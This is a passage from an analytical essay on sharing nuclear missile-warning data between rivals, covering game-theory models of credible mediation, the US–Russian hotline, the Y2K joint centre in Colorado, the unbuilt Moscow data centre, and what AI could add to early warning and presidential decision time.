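*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) presents a model in which costly reassurance persuades only when its cost is neither too low nor too high. Even then, ill-intentioned players sometimes copy it, so it is only just persuasive. It still makes conflict less likely to start. But if failed attempts may leak to the public, the conflicts that do start last longer, which is an argument for using a private channel during an alarm.

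Whether the information can be believed also depends on who controls the sensors. If the receiving state or a third party owned a sensor on the supplier's territory and could detect tampering, the supplier could no longer choose what the sensor reported. The supplier could still cut the power, but a loss of the feed during a crisis would itself be a warning. Ordinary breakdowns, however, would then cause a new kind of false alarm.

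National satellites offer another check. Suppose they would expose 80% of falsified feeds and never flag a genuine one. Even if every attacker falsified the feed, a silent feed that passed the check would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. The chance of an attack would fall from 91% to about 66%, below the threshold for launching. The check would have to use something other than the satellite readings that raised the alarm, because reusing them would count the same evidence twice. It could use cloud cover or an unrelated rocket launch, which a recorded feed would not match.

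A long record of accuracy may not be a sound basis for trust. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to rely on a source with uncertain motives. The source becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, but at some point it may benefit from exploiting that reputation. Ten years of accurate launch data would establish that the sensors work, but would reveal little about f, because an honest state and a patient deceiver would both have supplied it.

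Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, studied the same problem from the deceiver's side. Using a double agent or a broken code usually exposes it, so a rational government saves it for an occasion when the stakes are high. Leaders may therefore be most overconfident in their predictions of an opponent when those predictions matter most. Axelrod also concluded that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. In a later model of when to use cyber weapons, however, Axelrod (2014) noted that a double agent kept in reserve for too long may be discovered and become useless. Frequent, unpredictable checks on a shared feed would make waiting riskier for a state that had prepared a way to falsify the feed.

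### When a third party is believed

Andrew Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that neutrality can make a mediator less believable. In his model, one side is content with the status quo and does not know whether its opponent would fight to change it. A mediator has some information about this. If she says that the opponent is determined, the contented side offers more, and war becomes less likely than if she says that the opponent is weak. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore say "determined" whatever she believes, and the contented side will ignore her. It can believe a warning only from a mediator who leans towards its own side, because she would have told it if no concession were needed.

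Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri of Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Moscow was warning that NATO was preparing a ground invasion, and the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the success to Russia's sympathy for Serbia, but he acknowledges another explanation, that Russian and Serbian interests had already diverged. Two cases cannot settle the question, but he also cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which challengers did worse when they were allied with the mediator. That result fits his theory, though mediators can also put pressure on their allies.

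Kydd's model concerns willingness to fight, so applying it to a nuclear alarm is an inference. An intermediary that wanted above all to prevent a launch would have reason to report "no attack" even when it was unsure. Each government would find reassurance more convincing from an ally that would also tell it if an attack were under way. Two systems, each run by an ally of one side, might therefore persuade both governments if their reports agreed, when a single neutral system might persuade neither.

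A different theory favours neutral mediators. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two players who must divide something that war would partly destroy. Each is either strong or weak, and only that player knows which. Each reports its strength to the mediator in confidence. The mediator then proposes a division that does not always reveal the opponent's strength, and sometimes walks out when both claim to be strong. Weak players risk less by reporting honestly because their opponents may never learn that they are weak.

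A laboratory version by Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, makes the method easier to follow. Two players divide 100 points, and in one version each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A fight leaves only 70 points: a strong player takes them all from a weak one, while equals get 35 each. The mediator's rules are as follows:

- If both players report that they are weak, it proposes 50 each.
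- If only one claims to be strong, it proposes 70 for that player and 30 for the other five times in eight, and otherwise 50 each.
- If both claim to be strong, it proposes 50 each half the time and otherwise walks out, which leads to a fight.

If everyone is honest, a strong player who is offered 50 has a 3/7 chance of facing a weak opponent and a 4/7 chance of facing a strong one. Fighting would bring an average of 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 points, the same as accepting. The player therefore gains nothing by rejecting the offer, and only one game in eight ends in a fight.

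In Hörner and colleagues' model, such a mediator does as well as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions, and better than simple direct talks when war is very costly or when strong players are neither too common nor too rare. The mediator must be unbiased, have no information of its own, and be able to commit to walking out. The result also depends on what the players are hiding. In a competing model by Fey and Ramsay, where each side hides its cost of war rather than its chance of winning, mediation has no advantage over direct talks.

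Casella and colleagues tested the theory on 144 people, mostly students, using a computer mediator whose rules were displayed throughout. Weak players admitted their weakness 57% of the time to the computer and 31% of the time to each other. When only a third of players were strong, the figures were 64% and 30%. Yet the mediator produced peace no more often than direct talks did. One possible reason is that a strong player offered 50 gains nothing by fighting if everyone is honest, but does gain by fighting once some weak players pose as strong. In *When Does Mediation Work?*, a separate bargaining experiment, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux also found no general benefit from mediation. Their preliminary results suggest that it helps only people who trust the mediator.

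### What an AI intermediary would need

These models concern bargaining, and only the laboratory test used a machine as the mediator, so applying them to an AI system that assesses attack warnings is an inference. Such a system would first need information that neither rival could control. Kydd points out that a state with reason to bluff its opponent has the same reason to bluff the mediator. A system that received only what the two rivals chose to send would therefore process their lies as well as their accurate information.

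It would also have to prioritise accuracy over reassurance. If developers penalised false alarms much more heavily than missed attacks during training, the system would have the same credibility problem as Kydd's peace-loving mediator. Each government would need to know how the developers had weighted the two errors, and to confirm that the model in operation was the one it had examined.

Hörner and colleagues' conditions would be harder to meet. Confidentiality would mean that neither the rival nor the operator could extract the data a state had submitted. Commitment would mean that the system followed its rules even when breaking them looked more likely to keep the peace. Kydd doubts that any real mediator would do this, and objects that the mediator in this kind of theory is "really an automaton". Software is closer to an automaton than a diplomat is, provided that nobody can override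 it. For a warning system, the equivalent of a mediator walking out might be to withhold an assessment when one side's data looked doubtful. Both governments would then have to accept going without an assessment when they most wanted one.

Deliberate vagueness would suit some questions better than others. An intermediary could keep a submarine's location vague and still report that the submarine had launched nothing. But if the intermediary were sometimes vague about whether an attack was under way, neither side could use it for warning.

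### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Supporters of sharing can reply that it is meant to prevent wars that neither side wants, so it need not stop a determined attacker. Game theory gives this reply some support. In *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011), two leaders choose between aggression and peace without knowing how reluctant the other is to attack. A few leaders would attack even a peaceful rival. Fear of those few leads slightly less aggressive leaders to attack first, which in turn frightens leaders who are less aggressive still. If being caught unprepared is bad enough, this continues until all leaders choose to attack.

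Costless messages can help keep the peace, even though every leader, including a determined attacker, wants the other to stay peaceful. In the pattern that Baliga and Sjöström found, determined attackers and the most peaceable leaders both send a soft message, while fairly tough leaders, who mainly want to know what the other will do, send a hard one. Two hard messages lead to peace, because neither sender can be a determined attacker. One hard and one soft message lead both to attack. After two soft messages, peaceable leaders stay peaceful, because the fairly tough leaders who would have added to mutual fear have already identified themselves, though a peaceable leader occasionally trusts an attacker and suffers for it. If determined attackers are rare enough, peace is almost certain, as the two economists first proved in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004).

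This result applies to talk before either side has acted. The economist Robert Aumann had conjectured that in a similar game an agreement to cooperate would convey no information about what the players would do. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports an experiment in which messages did help people cooperate when they came before the sender's choice. A denial during a missile alarm comes after any decision to attack, so the experiment supports regular peacetime exchanges more than a call during an alarm.

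A further difficulty with the reply about accidents is that the receiving government does not know whether it is facing one. If it believes that every attacker would falsify the feed, a feed showing no attack will not change its judgment about whether it is under attack, even when the rival is innocent and the feed is honest. The government still needs data that an attacker could not easily produce, even when both sides have good intentions.

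When a launch is real, as in the Soviet exercise of 1980 or the Norwegian case of 1995, the other side can use radar to check an advance notice against the missile's path within minutes. An attacker could send the same notice as cover, but its missiles would have to follow the announced path, and an attack with hundreds of missiles could not pass for an exercise with four. In the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet Union could only have denied launching anything, as an attacker would also have done.

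## What nuclear rivals have shared and agreed so far

Washington and Moscow have exchanged messages about nuclear weapons since 1963. As far as is publicly known, they have watched live warning data together only once, for a few weeks around 1 January 2000, using only American data. They and other rivals have also agreed on several confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notifications, to reduce the risk of war by accident or misunderstanding. None of these arrangements used AI, and the evidence on them is historical and comes mostly from agreements, officials' statements and press reports.

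| Arrangement | What the parties exchanged | Who controlled it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Written messages between leaders | Each government wrote its own | Since 1963 |
| Sinai sensors | Detections of movement near two mountain passes | American civilians | 1976 to 1980, when Israel withdrew under its peace treaty with Egypt |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Notices required by treaties, and a few other messages | Each government wrote its own | Since 1988 |
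| US–Soviet launch notifications | Date, launch area and impact area | The launching state | Since 1988 |
| Temporary centre in Colorado | Processed American warning data | The United States | A few weeks, ending as planned in January 2000 |
| Joint Data Exchange Center | Processed warning data from both sides | Each side would have filtered its own | Agreed in 2000, never opened |

### Messages and launch notices

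During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the Kremlin and the White House took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct teletype link in June 1963 and opened it that August. The hotline has always carried text rather than voice. Its first serious use came in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could see the aircraft but needed Washington to explain why they had taken off.

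The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers grew out of a more ambitious plan. In 1983 a working group started by two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed centres where the superpowers would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident, and discuss doctrine and forces. The agreement the superpowers signed in September 1987 created only a secure message channel between the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. The main source for the channel's history is *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). Rose Gottemoeller negotiated New START for the United States, so she knows the channel well and has reason to view it favourably.

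Most of the traffic is routine. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American centre received 891 and sent 1,182, both more than the year before. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the United States kept sending notifications under it until June. The line stayed open for launch notifications and other messages, and staff tested it every two hours.

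The best-known unscheduled message dates from 11 September 2001. American forces had gone on higher alert and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the State Department used its centre to tell Moscow about the alert and say that it was "not directed at Russia". Moscow could easily believe this because the attacks that had caused the alert were on television. A state preparing a surprise attack could send the same message, so the episode is weak evidence that one would work without a visible emergency to explain the alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge little public evidence that the centres have prevented accidental escalation. But they make a good case that a notice sent through the Russian centre in 1995 would have reached the right officers before Russian radar detected the Norwegian rocket.

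Launch notifications are narrower still. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The agreement would have covered the Soviet submarine exercise that worried American officers in March 1980. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement for missile tests, and Russia and China signed one in 2009. China has refused a formal agreement with the United States, citing concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering, but it notified Washington before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024.

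Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, in *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements of this kind last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail. The pattern is real, but part of the reason may be that states give up so little by notifying each other of launches. The launching state chooses the words and reveals almost nothing that the other side's satellites would not soon detect. An agreement can survive a decade of poor relations because neither government gains much by leaving it, so how long it lasts is a poor measure of how much danger it removes.

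### The joint centre in Colorado

The Y2K computer bug prompted the first experiment with shared warning data. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Experts worried that a faulty satellite component or radar could falsely report an attack, though few thought the bug could launch a missile. American officials were particularly concerned about Russia's ageing equipment.

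Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share information on missile launches. Russia pulled out of the joint project in Colorado in March 1999, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and returned to the talks late that summer after considerable American prodding, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. The two defence ministers signed an agreement on 13 September. By late December, Russian officers were sitting beside Americans in a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base, near NORAD's command post.

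American officials had wanted to use data from both warning systems. The Russians refused to expose the strengths and weaknesses of theirs, a US defence official told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*). The centre therefore ran on American data, which NORAD processed before passing it on. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators. For any launch, the system would show them the time of liftoff, the starting point, the direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. The crew were supposed to confer and report to Moscow over a dedicated secure telephone line. Russia could add its own information by voice (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side*, 2000).

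Russian forces did fire three short-range Scud missiles into Chechnya, and American satellites detected them. According to press accounts, the crews in Colorado saw them too, but they had nothing to resolve because the centre's remit covered only launches of 500 kilometres or more. Officials in Washington told reporters that the firing was part of Russia's military campaign and unrelated to the computer bug, according to Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999). On 1 January the Pentagon official Pete Verga announced in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* that the centre had processed no incidents that met its criteria. The Russian officers' only reason to phone home had been Yeltsin's unexpected resignation.

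The crews showed that they could cooperate and that the telephones and displays worked, but they never had to decide whether an alarm was real.

The date change did cause one serious failure in the United States, where a ground station could not process data from a reconnaissance satellite system for several hours. The early-warning satellites were unaffected. At the Department of Defense's briefing of 4 January, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre defended waiting to tell the public until a backup was running, saying he would not have revealed a gap in American intelligence while it was still open. A reporter asked whether Russia would have told the centre if its own warning screens had gone blank. Hamre thought probably not, for the same reason. He said this was why the United States had offered the Russians a seat at American terminals, where they could look for themselves without admitting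 to a fault.

His answer is a good argument for sharing data before any alarm. It also means that the two sides would be least willing to disclose which of their sensors were broken, the information an outside checker would most need. In any case, Hamre did not expect a blank Russian screen to cause a launch. He argued that Russian officers would also see that American bombers had not dispersed and that the president was at a public ceremony, and would interpret the screen in that context.

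### What the permanent centre would have shown

On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, signed an agreement to build a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported that the center would cost $7 million and occupy a renovated schoolhouse. Sixteen Americans and seventeen Russians would have staffed it around the clock for ten years. This time both countries would have supplied data.

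Under the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, each side would filter its detections within its own warning system and send the processed results in near real time "if possible". Each would report, in phases, all ballistic missile launches by either side and all space launches, without revealing which sensor had detected them. Officials expected a delay of a minute or less, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement*. The centre would have shown the two sets of data on separate displays, side by side, rather than merging them into one picture.

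Each side would have had to report another country's launch only if it might threaten one of the two parties or cause a dangerous misunderstanding. If the Americans saw an Israeli missile that was not heading for Russia, they would not have had to report it. Reporters asked about the 1995 rocket, which the West had considered obviously harmless. An official replied that the rule was written with that case in mind and that launches near Russia's borders would generally have to be reported. The reporters had still found a weakness, because the side that knows a launch is innocent has to decide whether the other side might find it alarming, and it is badly placed to judge.

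The reports would also have been coarse. *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* (Steinbruner, 2001) says that, under an appendix to the agreement, they would have given the launch time to the minute and the direction of flight to one degree. For a missile that travels 8,000 kilometres, rounding the direction to the nearest degree moves the apparent landing point by up to about 50 kilometres to either side. The reports would have distinguished a single object from multiple objects without giving an exact number. Stanislav Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because it showed only five missiles, but a report of "multiple" objects could have meant five or several hundred.

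Two omissions would have made the reports hard to weigh as evidence. Steinbruner points out that the reports would have included no estimate of error, so officers could not easily have compared them with their own data. And because neither side would name its sensors, the receiving officers could not have told whether a report came from a satellite, a radar or both. It might have been confirmation from a second, physically different kind of sensor, or it might have repeated something they had already seen.

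### Why it never opened

The agreement left the project open to delay because it postponed negotiations on taxes and customs duties and barred construction until the two sides had agreed who would pay for any damage. Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on imported equipment and accept liability for the building work, but American officials did not want to set a precedent for projects elsewhere. According to a report carried by Fox News, Pentagon official Philip Jamison told a seminar in 2001 that testing could begin at the end of 2002 if diplomats settled these matters within two months, but they did not settle them in that time.

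Missile defence made a settlement less likely. George W. Bush took office in January 2001 committed to building defences that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited, and his administration put the centre under review along with much else it had inherited. By June the schoolhouse stood abandoned on an overgrown lot. Six years later, two unnamed Russian officials said that an American plan to base ten interceptors in Poland would end Moscow's interest in the centre, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. The agreement's ten-year term ended in June 2010 with nothing built. The following month, the two countries were still "intensifying dialogue" on the idea, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (2010).

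Taxes and liability were real obstacles, since the text forbade building without an agreement on liability, but they are hard to accept as the whole explanation for the permanent centre's delay. In 1999 the two governments opened a temporary centre about three months after their ministers signed the agreement, because they had a deadline that nobody could move. That centre was also much easier to build because it was on an American base and used American money and data. The permanent one required Russia to host American officers and reveal the output of a decaying warning system, and its planned completion date of June 2001 could slip. Once missile defence had damaged relations, neither government had enough reason to compromise on taxes.

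### Would it have helped?

Officials who supported the centre were asked why the two countries could not simply send each other the data. They answered that officers who worked together every day could question each other face to face about a doubtful launch, relay the question to senior commanders on both sides and settle it within minutes.

Geoffrey Forden, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2001 paper for the Cato Institute that the centre was "inherently ineffective" because the Russians would not believe American data when relations were tense. He wanted the United States to help Russia repair its own satellites. The four false alerts he examined partly support his argument. In three of them, a country's own satellites reassured its leaders that no attack was under way, but in the fourth, Petrov's, a new satellite system caused the alarm.

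Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, objected to both Forden's remedy and the centre. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) argued that repairing, upgrading or sharing warning systems was more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one. He noted that American submarine-launched missiles can reach Moscow in about 15 minutes or less, and that Russian radars detect incoming missiles late. In the scenarios he modelled, Russia might have confirmation from both satellites and radars only 10 to 17 minutes before impact, while the United States would usually have it 20 to 25 minutes before. He concluded that Russia could not depend on launch on warning in peacetime and probably planned to use it only after a crisis had given its forces time to prepare.

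On this view, it was useful that officers had learned to distrust Russia's decaying warning system. A sudden improvement would restore their confidence faster than it made the equipment reliable, and they might then act on an alarm they would previously have doubted. Podvig worried that American officers trusted their own system so much that they might not question a convincing false alarm. Leaders who believed that good warning data would let them manage a crisis might also be more willing to enter one.

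Podvig was equally worried about how a new data link would interact with the systems already in place. If one side's sensors detect an attack and the shared feed does not, officers in a crisis may conclude that the rival is hiding something, even though the feed exists to handle this situation. Silence from a sensor installed beside a missile silo to prove that the missile was still there might raise suspicions of tampering.

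He preferred that both countries keep all their missiles off alert most of the time, without revealing to each other when. No missiles would then be ready to launch in response to a false alarm, and an attacker could never be sure of catching the other side unprepared. The plan requires no shared data or trust, but each military would have to give up the ability to respond at once, which is the main thing that launch on warning is supposed to provide.

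Forden and Podvig rejected the same centre for reasons that appear to conflict, since officers cannot be misled by data they ignore, but the two dangers could arise at different times. Years of accurate reports might persuade both governments that they had solved the problem of false alarms and could safely keep their forces on alert. In a confrontation, they might then stop trusting the reports. Steinbruner, who wanted much more sharing, had a similar fear. He expected the centre to help modestly in normal times, but thought it would prove to have been "a potential catastrophe waiting to happen", despite its apparent success, if its limited data failed in a crisis.

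Steinbruner proposed removing the limits. Both countries would share radar signals, infrared sensor data and the algorithms that turn them into missile tracks, so that each would learn of any launch at the same moment and with the same precision. He acknowledged that the United States would lose any ability to attack Russia by surprise, but thought the exchange worthwhile. Russian specialists favoured a smaller first step, sharing full data on one area of common concern, such as Iran. The Americans preferred to add detail gradually for all areas, partly because complete data on any one area would reveal how good their sensors were.

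The centre never operated, so the critics had no more evidence than the supporters of how officers would behave there. Russia's withdrawal from the joint project in 1999 does favour the critics. Russia left over a war in which it was not fighting, so a shared centre might be closed or empty when a crisis made it useful. Podvig's claim that better warning would make accidents more likely is harder to accept as a general rule. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended quickly because officers could check the faulty displays against working sensors. His concern about contradictory reports is stronger, and it would apply to any system that gave officers a second opinion.

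### American sensors in Sinai

Forden saw a better use for joint centres in Asia, where the United States and Russia could supply China, India and Pakistan with data from sensors that none of the three controlled. Egypt and Israel had already tried a similar arrangement on the ground. Under a September 1975 agreement, Israel withdrew from the Mitla and Giddi passes, the main routes for an army crossing the Sinai. Egypt and Israel each kept one surveillance station there. Between the two stations, up to 200 American civilians ran three watch stations and several fields of unattended sensors that detected vibration, sound and heat. If the Americans detected armed forces entering either pass, or preparing to, they had to report it immediately to Egypt, Israel and the United Nations force in the area.

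The system worked from early 1976 until Israel's withdrawal under the 1979 peace treaty made it unnecessary. It is unusual among these cases because it ended through success. Both governments accepted the same reports from a third party, even though it was Israel's main weapons supplier.

Several features made this much easier than sharing missile warnings. Tanks take hours to cross a desert, so there was time to send someone to look. The sensors stood in a buffer zone and revealed nothing about either army's forces elsewhere. The agreement had also moved the armies apart, and the sensors monitored a settlement that both sides already wanted. Egypt had no nuclear weapons, and Israel has never acknowledged having any. The case is good evidence that former enemies can accept a third party's sensors, but not that they would rely on them with only a few minutes to decide about a nuclear launch.

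### Agreements and proposals on AI

Governments have said more about AI in nuclear decisions than they have agreed to do about it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima on 16 November 2024 was narrower. It affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but did not mention the information behind that decision. If an AI system misread a radar track and a president launched because of the error, the launch would be consistent with the Lima statement, because a human would still have decided. The 2022 promise comes closer to addressing this risk because it covers "informing" decisions. Neither text provides a way to check compliance.

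In late 2025, the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority for a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution does not bind states, and it asked for human control and oversight but not for any exchange of data or software. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 goes a little further because it would carry messages about particular events.

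Most proposals from outside government, including those of SIPRI's researchers and Daryl Kimball described earlier, are also limited to communication, common rules or human control. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes its CATALINK project as a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict from starting or escalating. Leaders could use it to reach each other when ordinary links had failed. It would improve on the 1963 hotline but would not pool sensor data or assess whether an attack was under way. The institute studies AI in nuclear command separately.

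Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose extending the risk reduction centres to Britain, France and China, starting with notices of missile launches, and inviting the CATALINK team to advise on the technology. They say AI-generated disinformation makes a channel with a known source more valuable. They expect difficulty in Beijing, where officials are not used to sending routine messages without approval from above.

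Only Steinbruner's and Forden's plans, both from 2001, would have rivals share the means of warning itself. Steinbruner's is closer to a shared AI model, because the two countries would have run the same algorithms on the same data. He was thinking of software that calculates a missile's path, which experts can check against the laws of motion. That check would not work for a model that had learned from examples to tell an attack from a test.

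### From shared screens to shared software

This history is better evidence of what governments will agree to than of what would happen during an alarm. The disputes over the Moscow centre had little to do with the technology. An AI system would also need a location, owners, and rules on secrecy and liability. Liability would be harder to settle than in 2000, when it mostly concerned a building.

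The 2000 agreement left open how the two sides would certify the centre's hardware and software, stating only that they would do so "as agreed", taking account of American technical standards and Russian law. Technicians could probably have worked this out for a program that displayed launch reports on a map. Certification would be central to sharing an AI model, because the two governments would have to agree on its training data, its acceptable error rates and every later update. No pair of rivals has yet negotiated anything like that.

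A common model would also need information that both sides refused to give. To learn how a missile launch looks to a particular satellite or radar, the developers would need that sensor's output and some knowledge of its errors, but under the Moscow agreement the two sides withheld even the sensor's name. If the model used only the filtered reports, which gave the launch time to the minute and the direction to the degree, it would have less information than officers on either side already had from their own systems.

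## What AI adds to early warning and where it fails

National warning systems are the best guide to what AI could contribute if secrecy were no obstacle, because a country's own software has full access to its sensor data. These systems have long used automation. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes early American warning radars whose computers filtered cluttered returns, and 1970s software that picked out missile plumes in satellite data. Such systems are predictable because they follow rules that developers wrote, and human operators validate the results, according to SIPRI (2024).

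Machine-learning software derives its own rules from examples. The case for using it in missile warning rests on engineering papers, purchasing documents and experts' arguments. No government is known to have released error rates for a machine-learning system it uses in nuclear warning.

### From detection to the duty officer

A hot spot that a satellite detects over a rival's missile field could be a burning rocket motor or, as in 1983, sunlight on clouds. A machine-learning system could compare how the spot brightens and moves with recordings of past launches and reflections. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that AI could notice unusual readings from a failing sensor, which is plausible because sensors produce plenty of ordinary data to learn from. Monitoring the sensors would not have caught the faulty chip of 1980, which corrupted messages after they had left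 the sensors, but a simple check that the numbers had arrived unchanged would have.

The software then has to link successive detections into a track. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) cite a method from three Chinese researchers that combines several scans within a "prediction gate", the area where a real object should appear next. Random noise seldom lands in the gate several times in a row, so the method produces fewer false tracks, though each extra scan takes time. In 2024 the American company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Agahi treats the software's success as an open question.

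Sensor fusion merges data from satellites, radars and other sources into one picture. If one sensor is noisy or fails, the others can compensate. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software to fuse video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports and show the result within five seconds, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The request covered space and missile threats in general and did not name nuclear warning.

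Software could also tell a space rocket from a ballistic missile by comparing the object's infrared signature with those of known missiles. Judging whether a missile is part of an attack is much harder. A perfect classifier would have correctly reported missiles during the Soviet exercise of March 1980, but someone would still have had to judge what they were for. Agahi doubts that AI has the political and military context to do so. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025) found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises, partly because such events are rare. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still have few past crises to learn from.

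American warning teams currently report "no", "medium" or "high" confidence that a threat is real. The Defense Innovation Unit wants "confidence-scored alerts", which could replace those words with a number. A language model could also write the duty officer a short summary of what the sensors had detected, the software's confidence level and which readings did not fit.

A good AI summary would fill a gap in how warnings reach the president. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, reported that in the most urgent cases a president would probably get the assessment by voice or video conference, without the visual aids that forecasters provide for hurricanes. But a summary can also leave out the one detail that matters, such as the number of missiles on Petrov's screen. An article in War on the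 Rocks (2025) imagines a sergeant who has less than two minutes to evaluate and report an alert, using new machine-learning tools that hide the raw data behind it.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains the optimists' argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Schelling's trade-off between the two errors does not rule this out, because better software can extract more information from the same sensors. The gain might still look modest to an officer facing an alarm. In the earlier calm-period example, making the satellite system's false alarms ten times rarer would raise the chance that an alarm meant a real attack from 9% to 50%. The larger benefit would be that officers faced far fewer alarms.

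### How many minutes software can save

Supporters often say that AI would give leaders more time. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) lays out a timeline of what would happen if Russia launched land-based missiles and the president chose to fire back before they arrived. The last column of the table is an estimate based on that timeline, not part of Blair's work.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What software could save |
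|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the missiles' heat | Almost nothing |
| 1–4 | Warning teams assess the data and report their confidence | One or two minutes |
| 4–9 | Officers contact the president and any advisers they can reach | Little, since people have to come to the phone |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | Some seconds, with a clearer display |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and teams confirm the attack | Some processing time, but the missiles must first come into view |
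| 10–17 | The president gets updates and deliberates | Nothing; this is the time that supporters want to extend |
| 17–22 | The president gives the order, and crews authenticate it and start the launch | Nothing, because decision-support has no part in this |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos | Nothing |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | Nothing |

Software might therefore save two or three minutes. Chambers and colleagues similarly argue that even perfect detection "would buy only additional seconds or minutes", because the missiles' flight time sets the limit.

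Software that saved two minutes in early warning could double the president's time to deliberate. Blair estimates that the president has up to seven minutes, but Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts the figure at two or three at best. The two estimates are compatible if the president waits for radar confirmation, which on Blair's timeline could come as late as minute 15 and leave only two minutes.

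The time needed to launch missiles after a decision is also uncertain, and estimates differ by more minutes than the software could save. NTI, an American non-profit, allows two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. Blair puts the time between the president's order and the first launch from a silo at five minutes. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive, estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a decision, which is closer to Blair's figure.

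If a submarine attacked from near the coast, there might be only a few minutes of warning. Each minute saved would then be a larger share of the warning time, but contacting the president could use up most of that time.

Better preparation might save more time than faster analysis. In Blair's timeline, officers spend up to five minutes getting people on the line, and Chambers and colleagues found that most senior advisers had little practice in nuclear decisions. They recommended training the advisers and looking harder for signs of an attack before any launch. AI could help find those signs by noticing unusual movements of missiles or crews, which might give hours of warning. Chambers and colleagues thought false positives at that stage would do limited harm because the warning would prompt planning, not a strike. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* expresses more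 concern about "left of launch" operations, in which a state predicts a launch and tries to disable the missile before it flies. A false positive there could start a war. Whether such warning is safe depends largely on what a government plans to do with it, which its rival cannot easily find out.

The same uncertainty applies to the minutes after a launch. Hays expects clearer warning data to allow longer conferences among more people, but a government could instead order a launch sooner. SIPRI (2025) warns that automated capabilities may push leaders to react faster and so raise the risk of miscalculation. Military buyers value speed. The Defense Innovation Unit, for example, wants its software to feed automated command systems as well as human operators. That request does not concern nuclear launch decisions, so it does not show how a president would use two extra minutes.

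Any time saved will be used for thought only if procedures reserve it for that, whereas fewer false alarms would help under any procedures. Chambers and colleagues suggested prioritizing the reduction of false alarms, partly by continuing to use several independent sources, because slightly earlier warning was of little use. Their advice is also sound for a shared system.

### What the software has to learn from

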